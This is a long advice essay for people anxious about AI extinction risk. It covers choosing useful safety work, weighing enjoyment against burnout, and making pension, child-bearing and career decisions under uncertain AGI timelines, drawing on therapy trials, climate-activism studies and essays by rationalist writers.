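1. List the options, including small ones and whatever they already do.
2. Cross out anything with a serious chance of doing harm.
3. For each option left, write a sentence about how it could help, and cross it out if they can't.
4. Choose among the rest, partly by what they would enjoy.
5. Set a date to review the choice, and write down what they hope to have seen by then.

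Imagine a software engineer with one free day a week. She lists five options: building a tool that makes AI agents work faster, emailing politicians that they will be dead by 2030, repeating a published safety test to see whether the result holds, tutoring newcomers to the field, and reading every new paper on alignment. She crosses out the tool because AI companies might use it to speed up the progress that worries her. She crosses out the emails because she can't defend the claim, and a politician who catches one exaggeration may ignore the next warning. She also crosses out reading every paper because she can't say how it would help anyone. That leaves the safety test and the tutoring, and she picks tutoring because she likes teaching. In three months she will check whether any of her students has finished a project.

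She looks for harm before she considers enjoyment because she might like building the tool best. After a happy month of work on it, she would find any harm in it much harder to see.

The sentence about how an option helps should name somebody who would act differently because of it, as in "Two of my students might get research jobs they would otherwise have missed." That may turn out to be false, but she can check it, whereas "It raises awareness" could describe almost anything.

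People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. In behavioural activation, as Greenberg described it to 80,000 Hours, depressed patients predict how much they will enjoy an activity, do it, and then rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. The engineer could test their own predictions in the same way by spending one Saturday on each option before choosing.

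### Why "plausibly good" replaces "best"

To find the best project, the engineer would need to know when AGI will arrive, which kinds of safety work will succeed, and what everyone else is going to do. Training newcomers looks valuable if AGI comes in 2045 but nearly pointless if it comes in 2028. Experts who disagree about the date will also disagree about how to rank the projects, and she could spend a year trying to settle the question. She can still tell that tutoring is probably more useful than rereading the news. Choosing "plausibly good" work means relying on differences like that one and no longer looking for finer ones that nobody can see.

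Rodriguez's rule of acting only for the worlds where effort makes a difference simplifies the comparison a little, but two projects may help in different worlds. Suppose effort matters in 30 worlds out of 100, and in 20 of those the engineer's students have enough time to become researchers. Tutoring helps only in those 20, while the safety test helps in all 30. The test is the better choice even if it does only 70% as much good in each world where it helps (30 × 0.7 = 21, against 20 for tutoring). But she doesn't know the 70% or the 20, so she shouldn't set aside her preference for teaching over a gap this small.

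People with a bleak view can look for useful work in the way Ladish recommends in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In Magic, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still save them. Ladish says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time searching for them, for example by looking for alignment strategies that might work, talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. He doesn't want people to bet everything on one clever scheme. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to pick one of them and work on it, even if the others will probably fail.

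Ladish admits that this can tempt people into assuming "comfortable improbabilities". Someone might decide that the only hope is for every AI company to stop voluntarily next year, and then plan as if they will. Working out how inspectors could verify such a halt avoids this mistake, because a halt without verification probably wouldn't last.

One commenter in the thread *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy or violent things?* had a more basic objection. One of a player's outs may be that the next few turns go better than expected, and in that case ordinary good play beats almost any gamble. The commenter wanted people to learn more about the game first. A reply said that finding outs is hard, but that people without any path to victory will probably lose anyway. The commenter's objection seems right when timelines are this uncertain. A student who abandons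 a degree for a long shot that must pay off by 2028 has made a bad trade if AGI arrives in 2040.

Sometimes people see how a project helps only afterwards. One person in AI safety wrote the first draft of a sentence that became the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed it. When this person wrote the draft, it felt like an interesting side project, and they couldn't have explained every step by which it would make the world safer. They find that reassuring, but they also warn against working on something with no idea why it might be good.

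One example can't show how often side projects succeed, because few people write about the ones that failed. But it does suggest that requiring a complete explanation in advance would rule out some good work. Here, a short explanation would have been enough, such as "If well-known researchers sign this, more people may take the risk seriously."

### What enjoyment is worth

Greenberg has a formula for how much a person produces of whatever they value, from the self-improvement book he wrote with the clinical psychologist Jeremy Stevenson:

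Value produced = time × efficiency × importance

Efficiency is output per hour. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that productive people tend to work more hours because that is the easiest change to make, and that for many of them it is the worst one. He has to keep reminding himself of this.

Suppose someone is choosing between two projects for the next 39 weeks. They dread project A but think it is more important, and they would enjoy project B.

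| | Hours a week | Efficiency | Importance | Weeks worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 26, then burnout | 6,500 |
| Project B | 38 | 0.8 | 8 | 39 | 9,485 |

All of these inputs are invented. A is slightly ahead in any one week, by 250 to 243, but B comes out ahead overall because the person is still working in week 39. They would have to last about 38 weeks on A to overtake B. If burnout were possible but not certain, B would still be ahead on average if the chance of burnout ending the work at week 26 were more than about 8%.

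Enjoyment isn't one of the three factors, so it helps only if it makes people more efficient or lets them keep working for longer. It doesn't always do either. People can burn out on work they love, partly because they don't want to stop.

With the hours, efficiency and weeks in the table, A produces more than B only if it is more than about 1.8 times as important, and in the table it is 1.25 times as important. The strongest objection to choosing by enjoyment is that real projects may differ in importance by far more than that. If A were ten times as important as B, 26 unhappy weeks on A would produce more than five times as much as 39 pleasant ones on B.

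Someone who doesn't know which of two projects matters more may still have good reason to choose one over the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that project A is ten times as important as project B and an 80% chance that it is half as important. On average, A is 2.4 times as important as B, so A is the better choice even though B probably matters more. Enjoyment should decide between projects only when a person has no good reason to expect a large difference in their importance.

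Someone who does have such a reason can still avoid the burnout. If working 38 hours a week on A let them last all 39 weeks, they would produce 7,410 instead of 6,500 without enjoying the work more. Greenberg compares this to training for the Olympics, where even athletes who care only about winning take rest days to avoid injury.

### Working without guilt

Some people would choose the 50-hour week anyway because they feel guilty when they rest. In *Replacing guilt*, a series of essays popular among effective altruists, Nate Soares describes people who feel guilty if they stop before they are falling over from exhaustion. He considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motivator. Andy Matuschak's notes on the essays summarise Soares's alternative, "rest in motion". Soares suggests that people treat moving along at a sustainable pace as their normal, restful state. Many expect to be at rest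 once they have met all their obligations, but the obligations will never run out.

He doesn't lower the standard for choosing work. A passage introducing *Replacing Guilt* on the Effective Altruism Forum advises readers to consider the actions available to them and take whichever seems most likely to lead to a good future. Readers still look for the best option, but only among those they can see at the time, and they needn't punish themselves afterwards for missing a better one.

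Giving up guilt as a motive can be frightening for someone who has relied on it since school. Greenberg suggests trying other motives on low-stakes tasks, such as working with a friend, promising oneself a reward, or following whatever is interesting about the subject. He borrows the term "clean fuel" for these motives from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. The engineer might prepare one tutorial out of curiosity instead of fear of looking stupid, and see whether it turns out any worse.

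### Does doing something make people feel better?

The strongest evidence that activity can improve mood comes from randomised trials of behavioural activation. *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier trials in which patients who received behavioural activation did better than control groups by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, or about 3.8 points on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

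Richards and colleagues then ran a larger trial, COBRA, to see whether behavioural activation worked as well as cognitive behavioural therapy. They randomly assigned 440 adults with major depression in England to up to 20 sessions of one treatment or the other, with up to four more if patients wanted them. After 12 months, both groups had an average score of 8.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 1.5 points, within the 1.9-point limit the team had set in advance. Junior workers with no professional training in therapy delivered the behavioural activation, while qualified therapists delivered the cognitive behavioural therapy. COBRA had no untreated group, so it can't show how many of these patients would have recovered anyway, and the earlier trials are better evidence on that.

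All of COBRA's patients had major depression, whereas very few of the people in Greenberg's survey seemed to. The patients also had a trained person helping them schedule activities, work out what set off their low periods, and find something to do instead of ruminating. The activities didn't have to help anyone else. A depressed alignment researcher might do better to rejoin a choir than to begin another alignment project. Greenberg thinks the results fit with advice to find a problem and go to work on it, but the trials didn't test that advice.

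Some respondents told Greenberg's team that their anxiety fell once they began work. This evidence is closer to the subject, but it has no comparison group. The same limitation applies to the advice of a longtime volunteer with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. He or she tells every new volunteer that "action is the antidote to anxiety".

Taking action didn't relieve this volunteer's anxiety at first. For about a year from March 2023, they gave money, helped with projects and volunteered online, and became more and more anxious. They felt that they were holding back, and one evening they broke down sobbing in the shower. They then started a local group and handed out flyers, terrified that people would mock them, but almost everyone was nice and the volunteer had fun. They now feel anxious when they take action and depressed when they don't, but the anxiety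 is about things like giving presentations rather than the end of the world. They still think it more likely than not that everyone will die soon. Their later work may have helped because it was bolder or because they met people, or they may have felt better because they had had more time to absorb the idea.

### What climate activists report

Climate activists, like people in AI safety, work on a real threat that no individual can remove. Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, asked whether activism protects people who are anxious about the climate. They studied 284 American adults aged 18 to 35, according to the review *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat*. Climate anxiety tended to go with symptoms of depression, but less so among people who took part in collective action. Individual action alone made no such difference,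 according to the summary in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*.

This is a correlation, and depression may have kept some people from joining in. In Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, Laelia Benoit, one of the researchers, described students who felt "kind of paralyzed" and did nothing, or only recycled. Her colleague Sarah Lowe had expected collective action to help by bringing people together and giving them a sense that they could make a difference. But in Ohio State University's *A balancing act* (2024), she also mentioned research on burnout among activists.

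Other surveys are less encouraging. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, more committed activists worried more and had worse mental health than less committed ones. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, an Australian study carried out after a terrible bushfire season, linked collective action to more psychological distress. Distress may also lead people to act. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* used two British surveys and found that anxious people were more likely to be activists.

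People give a more favourable answer when asked directly. In *Hope and Fear*, a survey of students in northern California, 57% agreed that addressing climate change or environmental damage helped them cope with their distress. Only 25% had joined a climate protest, so many of those who agreed must have had smaller actions in mind, such as not buying a product.

The most informative study, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026), followed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35 for a year. Of these, 151 called themselves environmental activists or volunteers, and the rest were a control group from the general population. The table shows how the activists and volunteers later compared with the control group, after adjusting for each person's starting score. Each row uses a different scale.

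| Measure | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 points higher | 2.2 points higher |
| General psychological distress | 3.7 points lower | No clear difference |
| Distress about climate change | 5.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Climate worries interfering with daily life | No clear difference | 5.5 points lower |

The activists were more upset about the climate after six months even though they felt better in general. If AI safety is similar, a new volunteer might become more distressed about AI for a while and wrongly conclude that the work was bad for them.

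But these people chose their own groups, and only 127 were left at 12 months. Activists who had burned out may have been less likely to answer the last survey. Most importantly, the participants were already activists or volunteers when the study began, so the study can't show what happens when somebody starts this kind of work. It is a little strange that their wellbeing rose so much in six months if they were only carrying on as before.

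### How the choice can go wrong

People who want to enjoy their work can easily persuade themselves that whatever they enjoy is useful. Greenberg thinks this is more likely when people believe everything they do must serve the mission, because they then have to invent an altruistic reason for seeing their friends. He would rather they admitted they see their friends because they like them. The engineer can go to a reading group for fun and say so, without counting it as AI safety work. She could also ask herself whether she would pay a stranger to do the tutoring. If she wouldn't, she probably doesn't believe her own explanation of how it helps.

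Work can also be a way of avoiding fear. Someone who fills every evening with projects so that they never have to think about extinction may seem to be coping well until they catch flu and have to rest for a week. Keeping one Sunday free could show them sooner how they feel when they stop. Boredom or a bit of guilt is nothing to worry about, but panic suggests that they are using work to avoid their fear, as other people use the news. The PauseAI volunteer advises anyone who is in crisis, or working at a pace they can't keep up, to put recovery first, since others will carry on the work in the meantime.

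Fear also makes people hurry. A frightened person may publish a dangerous technique to prove it exists, or accuse a company without checking the facts. Ladish says that playing to one's outs is no excuse for carrying out bad plans, and that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. A commenter in the same thread didn't find this very reassuring, because telling people not to do something is a weak safeguard. A firmer rule would be to wait a week before doing anything that can't be undone, and to show the plan first to someone likely to object. The engineer can start tutoring without waiting, because they can stop if it goes badly.

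## Deciding about savings, children and careers when timelines are uncertain

Cashing in a pension, leaving a degree or deciding against children is much harder to undo than starting a Saturday project, and people often face these choices when they are already frightened. Dread also affects smaller decisions. One forum user who grinds their teeth leaned against getting a mouth guard because AGI might arrive before the damage mattered, though tooth enamel doesn't grow back. They also planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand, which they will probably be glad of whenever AGI comes.

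Someone who accepts that they may have three years or fifty could decide like this:

1. Work out how hard each choice would be to undo, and whether waiting would close off an option.
2. Imagine how it would turn out if AGI came soon and went badly, came soon and went well, or took decades.
3. Put off anything irreversible until the worst of the fear has passed.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who decide this way end up better off. The evidence in this section is mostly people's explanations of their own choices, with some arithmetic.

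### Why a pessimist might live normally

Zvi thinks AGI, if built fairly soon, will very likely wipe out everything of value. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that a normal life is worth living anyway. Much of his case is about people who bet against a normal future and then have to live in it. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, then feels hollow while the bills arrive. Admitting the mistake also gets harder as its consequences get worse. Someone who stays healthy and solvent, however, can still help if an opportunity comes up later.

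He applies this to debt. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and plans to repay it has to start preparing now, so they gain little. If they don't plan to repay it and 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year, they are in trouble. He makes an exception for mortgages.

Zvi compares the risk from AI to the risk of nuclear war. Staff at the RAND Corporation, which worked on American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live to need them. He says this may not have been so crazy given the close calls of the Cold War, but he doesn't think the nuclear risk should have changed most people's lives. The comparison is less helpful for someone with a p(doom) of 70%, because Zvi describes the nuclear risk as small. His claim that pleasure soon turns hollow is a guess, and he allows that people differ.

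*Dying with Whimsy* predicts that AI will transform the world within one to four years and puts the chance of doom at 50%. The writer used to believe in delayed gratification and in saving hard to retire early, but now recommends spending money on things that improve life, taking trips, singing karaoke and wearing cat ears. In a footnote, the writer gives only about a 50% chance that the transformation falls within those one to four years, and says it could take around ten years longer. The writer also advises against doing physically dangerous things, since the future might turn out fine.

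Most of this list would suit Zvi, who also recommends doing the most important things on a bucket list early. Karaoke is worth doing even if timelines are long. But the writer now considers it a waste of time to dwell on old rules such as "don't burn bridges", and a damaged relationship may still matter in 2040.

In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah describes living in two worlds: a Fast World with only a few years left, and a Slow World where there is always next year. She thinks people should work on AI risk in the Fast World but not live there. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to share their hope of decades together without silently counting down. She also thinks living in the Slow World keeps people from spending money they'll miss and leaves them open to bets that take longer to succeed.

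She calls this a form of denial and wants to "delude myself as thoroughly as I can", but she doesn't need to go that far. A person who gives long timelines a 30% chance already has a good reason to keep those longer-term plans open, and can be happy about an engagement without being certain that the couple will grow old.

### Whether to pay into a pension

In *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes recalls meeting an alignment researcher at a London party in 2022. Nobody at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to pay in less. In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Tangermann relays a report in The Atlantic that Nate Soares and others have stopped saving. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* that Musk also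 thinks savings won't matter, but because he expects AI to create great abundance.

Suppose someone aged 35 can pay 100 into a pension, their employer adds 50, and the money grows by 4% a year after inflation for 30 years:

(100 + 50) × 1.04³⁰ = about 486

Paying in the 100 does as well on average as spending it today if *p* × 486 = 100, where *p* is the chance that they can use the money later and that it is worth as much to them then as money is today. That makes *p* about 21%. Without the employer's 50, the pot would be 324 and the break-even chance about 31%.

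Someone can believe in fairly short timelines and still pass this test. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance of AGI before they retire. If it comes, they think there is a 40% chance that it kills everyone, a 40% chance that it makes everyone rich, and a 20% chance that people still need savings. The chance that their pension will be useful is then 20% + (80% × 20%) = 36%.

At an event Tobes ran in 2023, guests placed notes on a graph to show their forecasts. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe in about 20 years, and the next largest was around a 75% chance in about seven. By their own forecasts, people in the second cluster had at most a 25% chance of using a pension, which is enough to justify paying into one if their employer also contributes, but not otherwise. Allowing for futures in which everyone is rich would lower their chance of using a pension further.

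These results depend more on the late end of a person's timeline than on its middle. After two impressive AI releases in a single week, one commenter on the forum copy of Tobes's memoir regretted every contribution they had made to their pension. They explained that their median date had moved less than the late tail, which was now shorter. Others replied that they were still paying into their pensions.

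*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests a simpler rule, which is to multiply what you would otherwise save by your estimate of the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time you retire. The person in the example would save a fifth as much as normal. The rule leaves out futures in which AGI arrives and people still need money, and the post says a fuller calculation might call for saving somewhat more. The post also makes an exception for generous employer contributions. You can combine the two methods by paying in enough to get the employer's full contribution and saving less beyond that.

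The break-even sum leaves out several things, including the fact that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. If the saver will be so comfortable at 65 that each pound is worth half as much to them as it is now, the break-even chance doubles to 41%. If they would otherwise be poor at 65 and each pound is worth twice as much, it falls to about 10%.

AGI could also change the returns. If growth rose to 10% a year for the last 20 of the 30 years, the pot would be about 1,490 and the break-even chance only 7%. But the same boom might make everyone rich, and the pot would hardly matter. It might also put the saver out of work, and they would need the money badly.

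The sum also assumes that the saver can't touch the money for 30 years, which isn't always true. In the United States, Zvi says, emptying a retirement account early costs 10% of the funds plus tax and takes about a week. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, jefftk (2024) lists other ways to withdraw the money. For example, people with a Roth 401k, a common workplace account, can move it into a personal account and withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty, although some have to leave their job first. He adds that these accounts have some protection in a bankruptcy. British savers have less flexibility, since most can't draw on a private pension before 55, rising to 57 in 2028. Someone who expects AI to take their job in 2029 may need savings they can reach that year more than a bigger pension.

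### Whether to have children

Nobody can undo having a child, and people who wait may lose the chance to have one. People who have written about this decision disagree about AI forecasts, but also about what a short life is worth and how much of their work they would give up for a child.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, a mother who writes about effective altruism and family life, considers whether having a child is fair to the child. She thinks a reasonably happy life cut short is better than never being born, and her older children told her they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. She notes that this assumes the worst outcome is death. She hasn't worked out what she would think if it were a future of torture, and advises anyone undecided about having children to consider that more carefully than she has.

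Because of AGI, Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote *Mourning a life without AI*, doesn't expect to raise a family. One commenter told him that he would very probably be able to, so he should say he doesn't want to. They disagreed partly because she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, while he thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone within 19. By raising a family, he also meant raising a child to 18. Another reader thought it was wrong to create a child whom one expects to die young. Someone answered that they would want to have been born even if their parents had known they would die at ten.

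In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a woman expecting her second child writes that she had once assumed a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first baby was born, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Commenting on Jurkovic's post, another person said they dreaded having a baby they couldn't protect and hoped to become a parent once AI had made the world safe.

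Others worry mainly that a child would interfere with their work. A parent quoted in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* decided against a second child because their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 had risen from 30% to over 70%, and another child would have got in the way of their work on AI risk. In her interview with Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez said that some people delay or skip having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. She chose to have one, and in a September 2025 conversation with Wiblin she was six months pregnant and "extremely excited to have a kid", though nausea had kept her from working as much for the first three months. Wise accepts either choice, but thinks it would be corrosive if people in a field came to see childlessness as proof of dedication.

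*My kids won't be workers* describes another option, which is to wait. Its writer would probably have children only after AGI arrives, to see its effects first, and expects to be in their 30s by then. Waiting is much riskier for someone who is 39 or hasn't met a partner yet. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, they may have given up having children because of a wrong forecast.

Wise sends her children to an ordinary school because she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who leaves them unprepared for a fairly normal future. She also travels with them more, even when they miss lessons, and tries to have more fun with them. She is unlikely to regret these choices whether AGI comes in three years or thirty.

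### Careers that don't depend on one date

A career plan can also do tolerably well across several timelines or very well on just one. Suppose a student is choosing between leaving university for a campaign that has to succeed by 2028, starting a five-year PhD, and taking a job testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They score each plan out of ten for each date when AGI might arrive (the scores are invented):

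| Plan | AGI in 3 years | In 10 years | In 30 years | Average if the chances are 30%, 40%, 30% | Average if they are 70%, 20%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| PhD | 0 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Testing job | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The job isn't the best plan for any single date, but it ranks first across the wider spread of dates and a close second when the student is 70% sure that AGI is three years away. The PhD would easily rank first if the student were fairly sure that AGI was 30 years away. Someone with an unusual talent for campaigning might reasonably score campaigning higher, and the field probably needs some people who plan for each date.

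Around their 29th birthday, one alignment researcher decided to plan as if they had four years before AGI was close enough to change their work substantially, followed by a final three years in which companies would knowingly be building AI that might take over. Four years was shorter than their median estimate. They expected to have little time to invent new safety methods in the final three years, so they would probably want to work at or closely with an AI company during that period.

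The researcher compared the coming year to the first year of a four-year degree. Each month is about 2% of the whole, which matters but doesn't justify rushing. They had spent much of the previous year exhausted and rushed, and guessed that this had made them less productive. They planned to put about 70% of their effort into current research and 20% into learning things with no immediate use, and to talk to people at AI companies about the final phase. They would lose very little by having those conversations if AGI turns out to be far away. Anyone else using this plan would need to set their own dates.

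### Deciding while frightened

Zvi recalls an earlier group who made drastic choices because of confident predictions that didn't come true. He suspects they mostly picked up their confidence from one another. They might have noticed this if they had waited a month and talked to someone outside the group.

A frightened person can usually find a smaller step that keeps the larger choice open. They might lower their pension contributions to the level their employer matches, without cashing anything in, or ask their university for a term's leave before deciding whether to drop out. They can then set a date a few weeks away to make the larger decision, and write down what they would choose if AGI were two years away and if it were 20.

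Some choices can't be put off until a person feels calmer. A 41-year-old who wants a child can't delay the decision for long, and a job offer may expire within days, but there is still time to sleep on either decision.

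## Living with a bleak estimate without constant fear

Someone can write down their estimates on a calm day, look for mistakes, listen to people who disagree, and still put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. Remembering that the future is uncertain may lower their estimate from 100% to 90%, which isn't much relief. They can keep checking their reasoning, but they also have to cook dinner and sleep.

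Most advice for people in this position comes from essays and interviews in which people describe what works for them, which doesn't show whether it would help anyone else. Trials with cancer patients provide better evidence about coping with realistic fears, though they did not study fears about AI.

### Acceptance, denial and giving up

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg imagines a patient who has about a year to live. The patient can do a few things to improve their chances but will probably die anyway. He thinks it would be healthy for the patient to fully accept that they may die and still do everything that might help.

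Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of surviving with treatment and a 3% chance without it (the numbers are invented). A patient in denial may skip appointments because they are sure they will live, and a patient who has given up may skip them because they are sure they will die. A patient who accepts the odds goes, because treatment more than triples their chance of surviving.

Greenberg sees another problem with denial. Because the patient hasn't taken in the danger, the thought of dying keeps coming back and they have to keep fighting it off. He uses "acceptance" to mean ending that fight. The patient stops telling themselves that this can't be happening, but they don't have to be fine with it.

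Greenberg also describes acceptance as adjusting one's expectations to fit reality. A bank balance of $7,000 feels awful to someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam, but delights someone who had $4,000 and unexpectedly received $3,000. Ruby, who wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, once hoped to live for thousands of years because technology might defeat ageing, so dying within a decade or two feels like a huge loss. A commenter who had suffered months of panic attacks asked whether that long future had ever been likely, since the technology it required could also have killed everyone. If it hadn't been, they were grieving for something they never had, as if the $10,000 had never been in the account. Ruby replied that the hope had been justified, though not obviously so.

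Getting used to a risk may be harder than getting used to a loss. The person with $7,000 knows their balance, but someone with a p(doom) of 90% doesn't know whether they have five years left or fifty. Ruby guesses that the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%, and is tempted to round it down to zero because certain doom would be easier to live with and bad news would hurt less without hope. Ruby resists because that would mean believing something for comfort, even though the belief is horrible.

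Ruby recommends accepting feelings, an idea borrowed partly from acceptance and commitment therapy. Ruby thinks people should still try to change the situation, but that dread is bearable and nobody has to drop everything to get rid of it. Ruby has a tattoo on their left wrist as a reminder of this. They eat a good meal or play with their daughter while still feeling some dread, and find that it fades more often when they don't fight it.

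In *For every ailment under the sun*, Duleba describes grieving as something a person can do deliberately. She lets herself feel how afraid she is for her three children until she can barely breathe. She finds she can't physically sustain this for long. The feeling peaks and recedes, and she remembers that her children are still here. Then she puts the grief aside to do other things and returns to it later.

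Some people keep themselves in a state of emergency so that they never have to do this. One campaigner against AI development suspects that people repeat "three years" like a mantra, telling themselves that they only have to keep going until they either succeed or die. They may be afraid that they would stop fighting if they let the danger sink in. The campaigner says that some become so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying. (Anyone who begins to look forward to dying should contact a doctor or a crisis line that day, whatever they believe about AI.)

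A person can also become too calm. A 21-year-old wrote on a forum that meditation and coaching had freed them from anxiety about a doom they still thought possible or even likely. The person they were advising worried that this calm could turn into a belief that everything would be fine. The 21-year-old agreed that such calm can lead people to do less than they should if they aren't careful.

### Keeping score when you expect to lose

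It is hard to get excited about raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.8% to 1.5%. In his "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky proposed a way of valuing improvements like this. He measured success by the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and put them on a logarithmic scale:

Dignity gained = log₂(odds after ÷ odds before)

Anyone who doubles the odds earns one point, however low the odds were to begin with.

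| Odds of survival before | Chance before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| 1 to 8 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 8.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 |

If humanity's odds of survival were 1 to 128, seven doublings would make them even. The first doubling would raise the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, and the last by nearly 17. But the last would add that much only because of the six before it, and on Yudkowsky's scale the people who contributed each doubling get equal credit.

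Aiming for dignity means trying to improve the odds, so it isn't a way of giving up. It also doesn't require cheerfulness. Yudkowsky regrets what he expects to happen and thinks pretending otherwise would be beneath him.

Ruby recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan that feels less than 70% likely to succeed. If so, someone whose plan has a 3% chance of saving the world may have secretly convinced themselves that the chance is much higher. If their goal were to earn a dignity point instead, they might have a real 70% chance of success and wouldn't have to deceive themselves to stay motivated.

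The score can be misleading when a project is a gamble. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1%. One project would certainly double it to 2%, while another has a 10% chance of raising it to 30% and otherwise does nothing. The gamble is better because it raises the chance of survival to 3.9% on average, but it scores only about 0.54 points on average, compared with about one for the safe project. Yudkowsky would probably distrust the 10% estimate. He thinks clever schemes in an untested field almost never work as well as expected, and desperate ones usually do harm.

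Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, objected to using dignity points as a motive. He thinks people have learned from stories that if there won't be a happy ending, they must be in a tragedy, so they slump when they hear that survival is unlikely. Scammell and DivineMango quote his answer that we don't live in a story and can just do what makes us "strongest and happiest". Dignity points don't help much with this, since they keep a person thinking about how well humanity will die.

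Ladish similarly found the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing. It made him picture a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but, unlike Greenberg's patient, has stopped fighting to survive. He thought his own advice to "play to your outs" differed from Yudkowsky's mainly in its connotations, so people can choose whichever one makes them want to get back to work.

In *A Way to Be Okay*, Duncan Sabien's standard is having done his best, given "what I had and where I was." This standard doesn't depend on the odds. An alignment researcher whose project fails may earn no dignity points but can still meet it. It could be harsh for someone who always feels they could have done more. They would need to take the part about circumstances seriously, because illness or lack of sleep may have limited what they could do on a given day.

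Yudkowsky allowed himself something similar. He worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort seemed to matter most then, and he burned himself out to some degree. Once he thought the odds were much worse, he took some time partly off and decided he could be a little kind to himself. Ruby mentions a colleague's related idea that people could make a deal with themselves across possible worlds, working harder in worlds where their efforts make more difference and spending more time on hobbies in the others.

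### Enjoying life now and preparing for later

Ruby compares the situation to a loved one's terminal illness, except that Ruby and everyone they could ever love are ill too. The comparison is also a guide to how to live. Few people would tell a dying friend to spend every remaining day looking for a cure, or to stop looking altogether.

Ruby calls enjoying good things now "harvesting" and preparing for good things later "sowing". Ruby gives several reasons to keep harvesting, even though most of the possible value is in the future because the future could be so large. People work better when they have fun and see their families, and if the future never comes, they will at least have enjoyed something. They may also lose sight of what they are trying to save if they never enjoy any of it.

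In theory, a high p(doom) should shift the balance away from investing in the future and towards the present, particularly if nobody can do anything about the danger. If people can still reduce it, investing in the future is worth more. Ruby thinks that in practice the balance depends mostly on what each person needs to stay healthy.

This approach also helps with the feeling that a short future isn't worth having. Ruby asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of their million dollars in a fire would burn the last $1,000. Ruby also remembers reading about a man who couldn't afford to travel the world. He loved travel for the food, so he ate at foreign restaurants in his own city.

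Ruby refuses to cope by avoiding thoughts of doom, and would rather think about it too much than too little. This may suit someone who can think about doom and then get on with their day, but not someone who already checks the news all day. One commenter thought Ruby's approach sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with mental rituals to keep p(doom) feeling high. The commenter suggested spending one to five minutes privately making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero, as an exercise rather than a new belief. The commenter also keeps a short list of what they care about, with their job first, family second and doom third. A stranger can't diagnose OCD from an essay, but Ruby does recommend exposure and response prevention, a standard OCD treatment, to people who can't think about anything except doom.

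### Deciding not to fall apart

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (late 2025), Yudkowsky gives three reasons why the approaching end of the world hasn't driven him mad. First, as a writer, he thinks a character who goes mad because the world is ending is an obvious cliché. Second, he remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, so he spends little time on how it makes him feel. Third, he simply decides to stay sane.

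He carries out this decision by not telling himself that he will fall apart. He compares it to a trick for getting out of bed, where he pictures himself standing up a few seconds from now and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he uses it as a plan. Similarly, he thinks people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to fall apart may be rehearsing it.

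Most people couldn't copy all this, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to. He also treats illness as a separate case, for which medication may work better than clearer thinking. But a person could copy part of the third method by listening for sentences like "I'll lose it when the next model comes out" and replacing them with a plan, such as "When the next model comes out, I'll read one summary and then go to choir."

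Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction and found it useful to hear that he could choose not to. Another reader had a different problem, because someone who finds meaning in expecting to leave a mark on the world may not know how to respond sanely if the world won't survive. One answer was that staying still and dying quietly is better than going crazy, and that anybody who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. That answer won't satisfy many people, but it means they can stay calm before they have worked out what their life is for.

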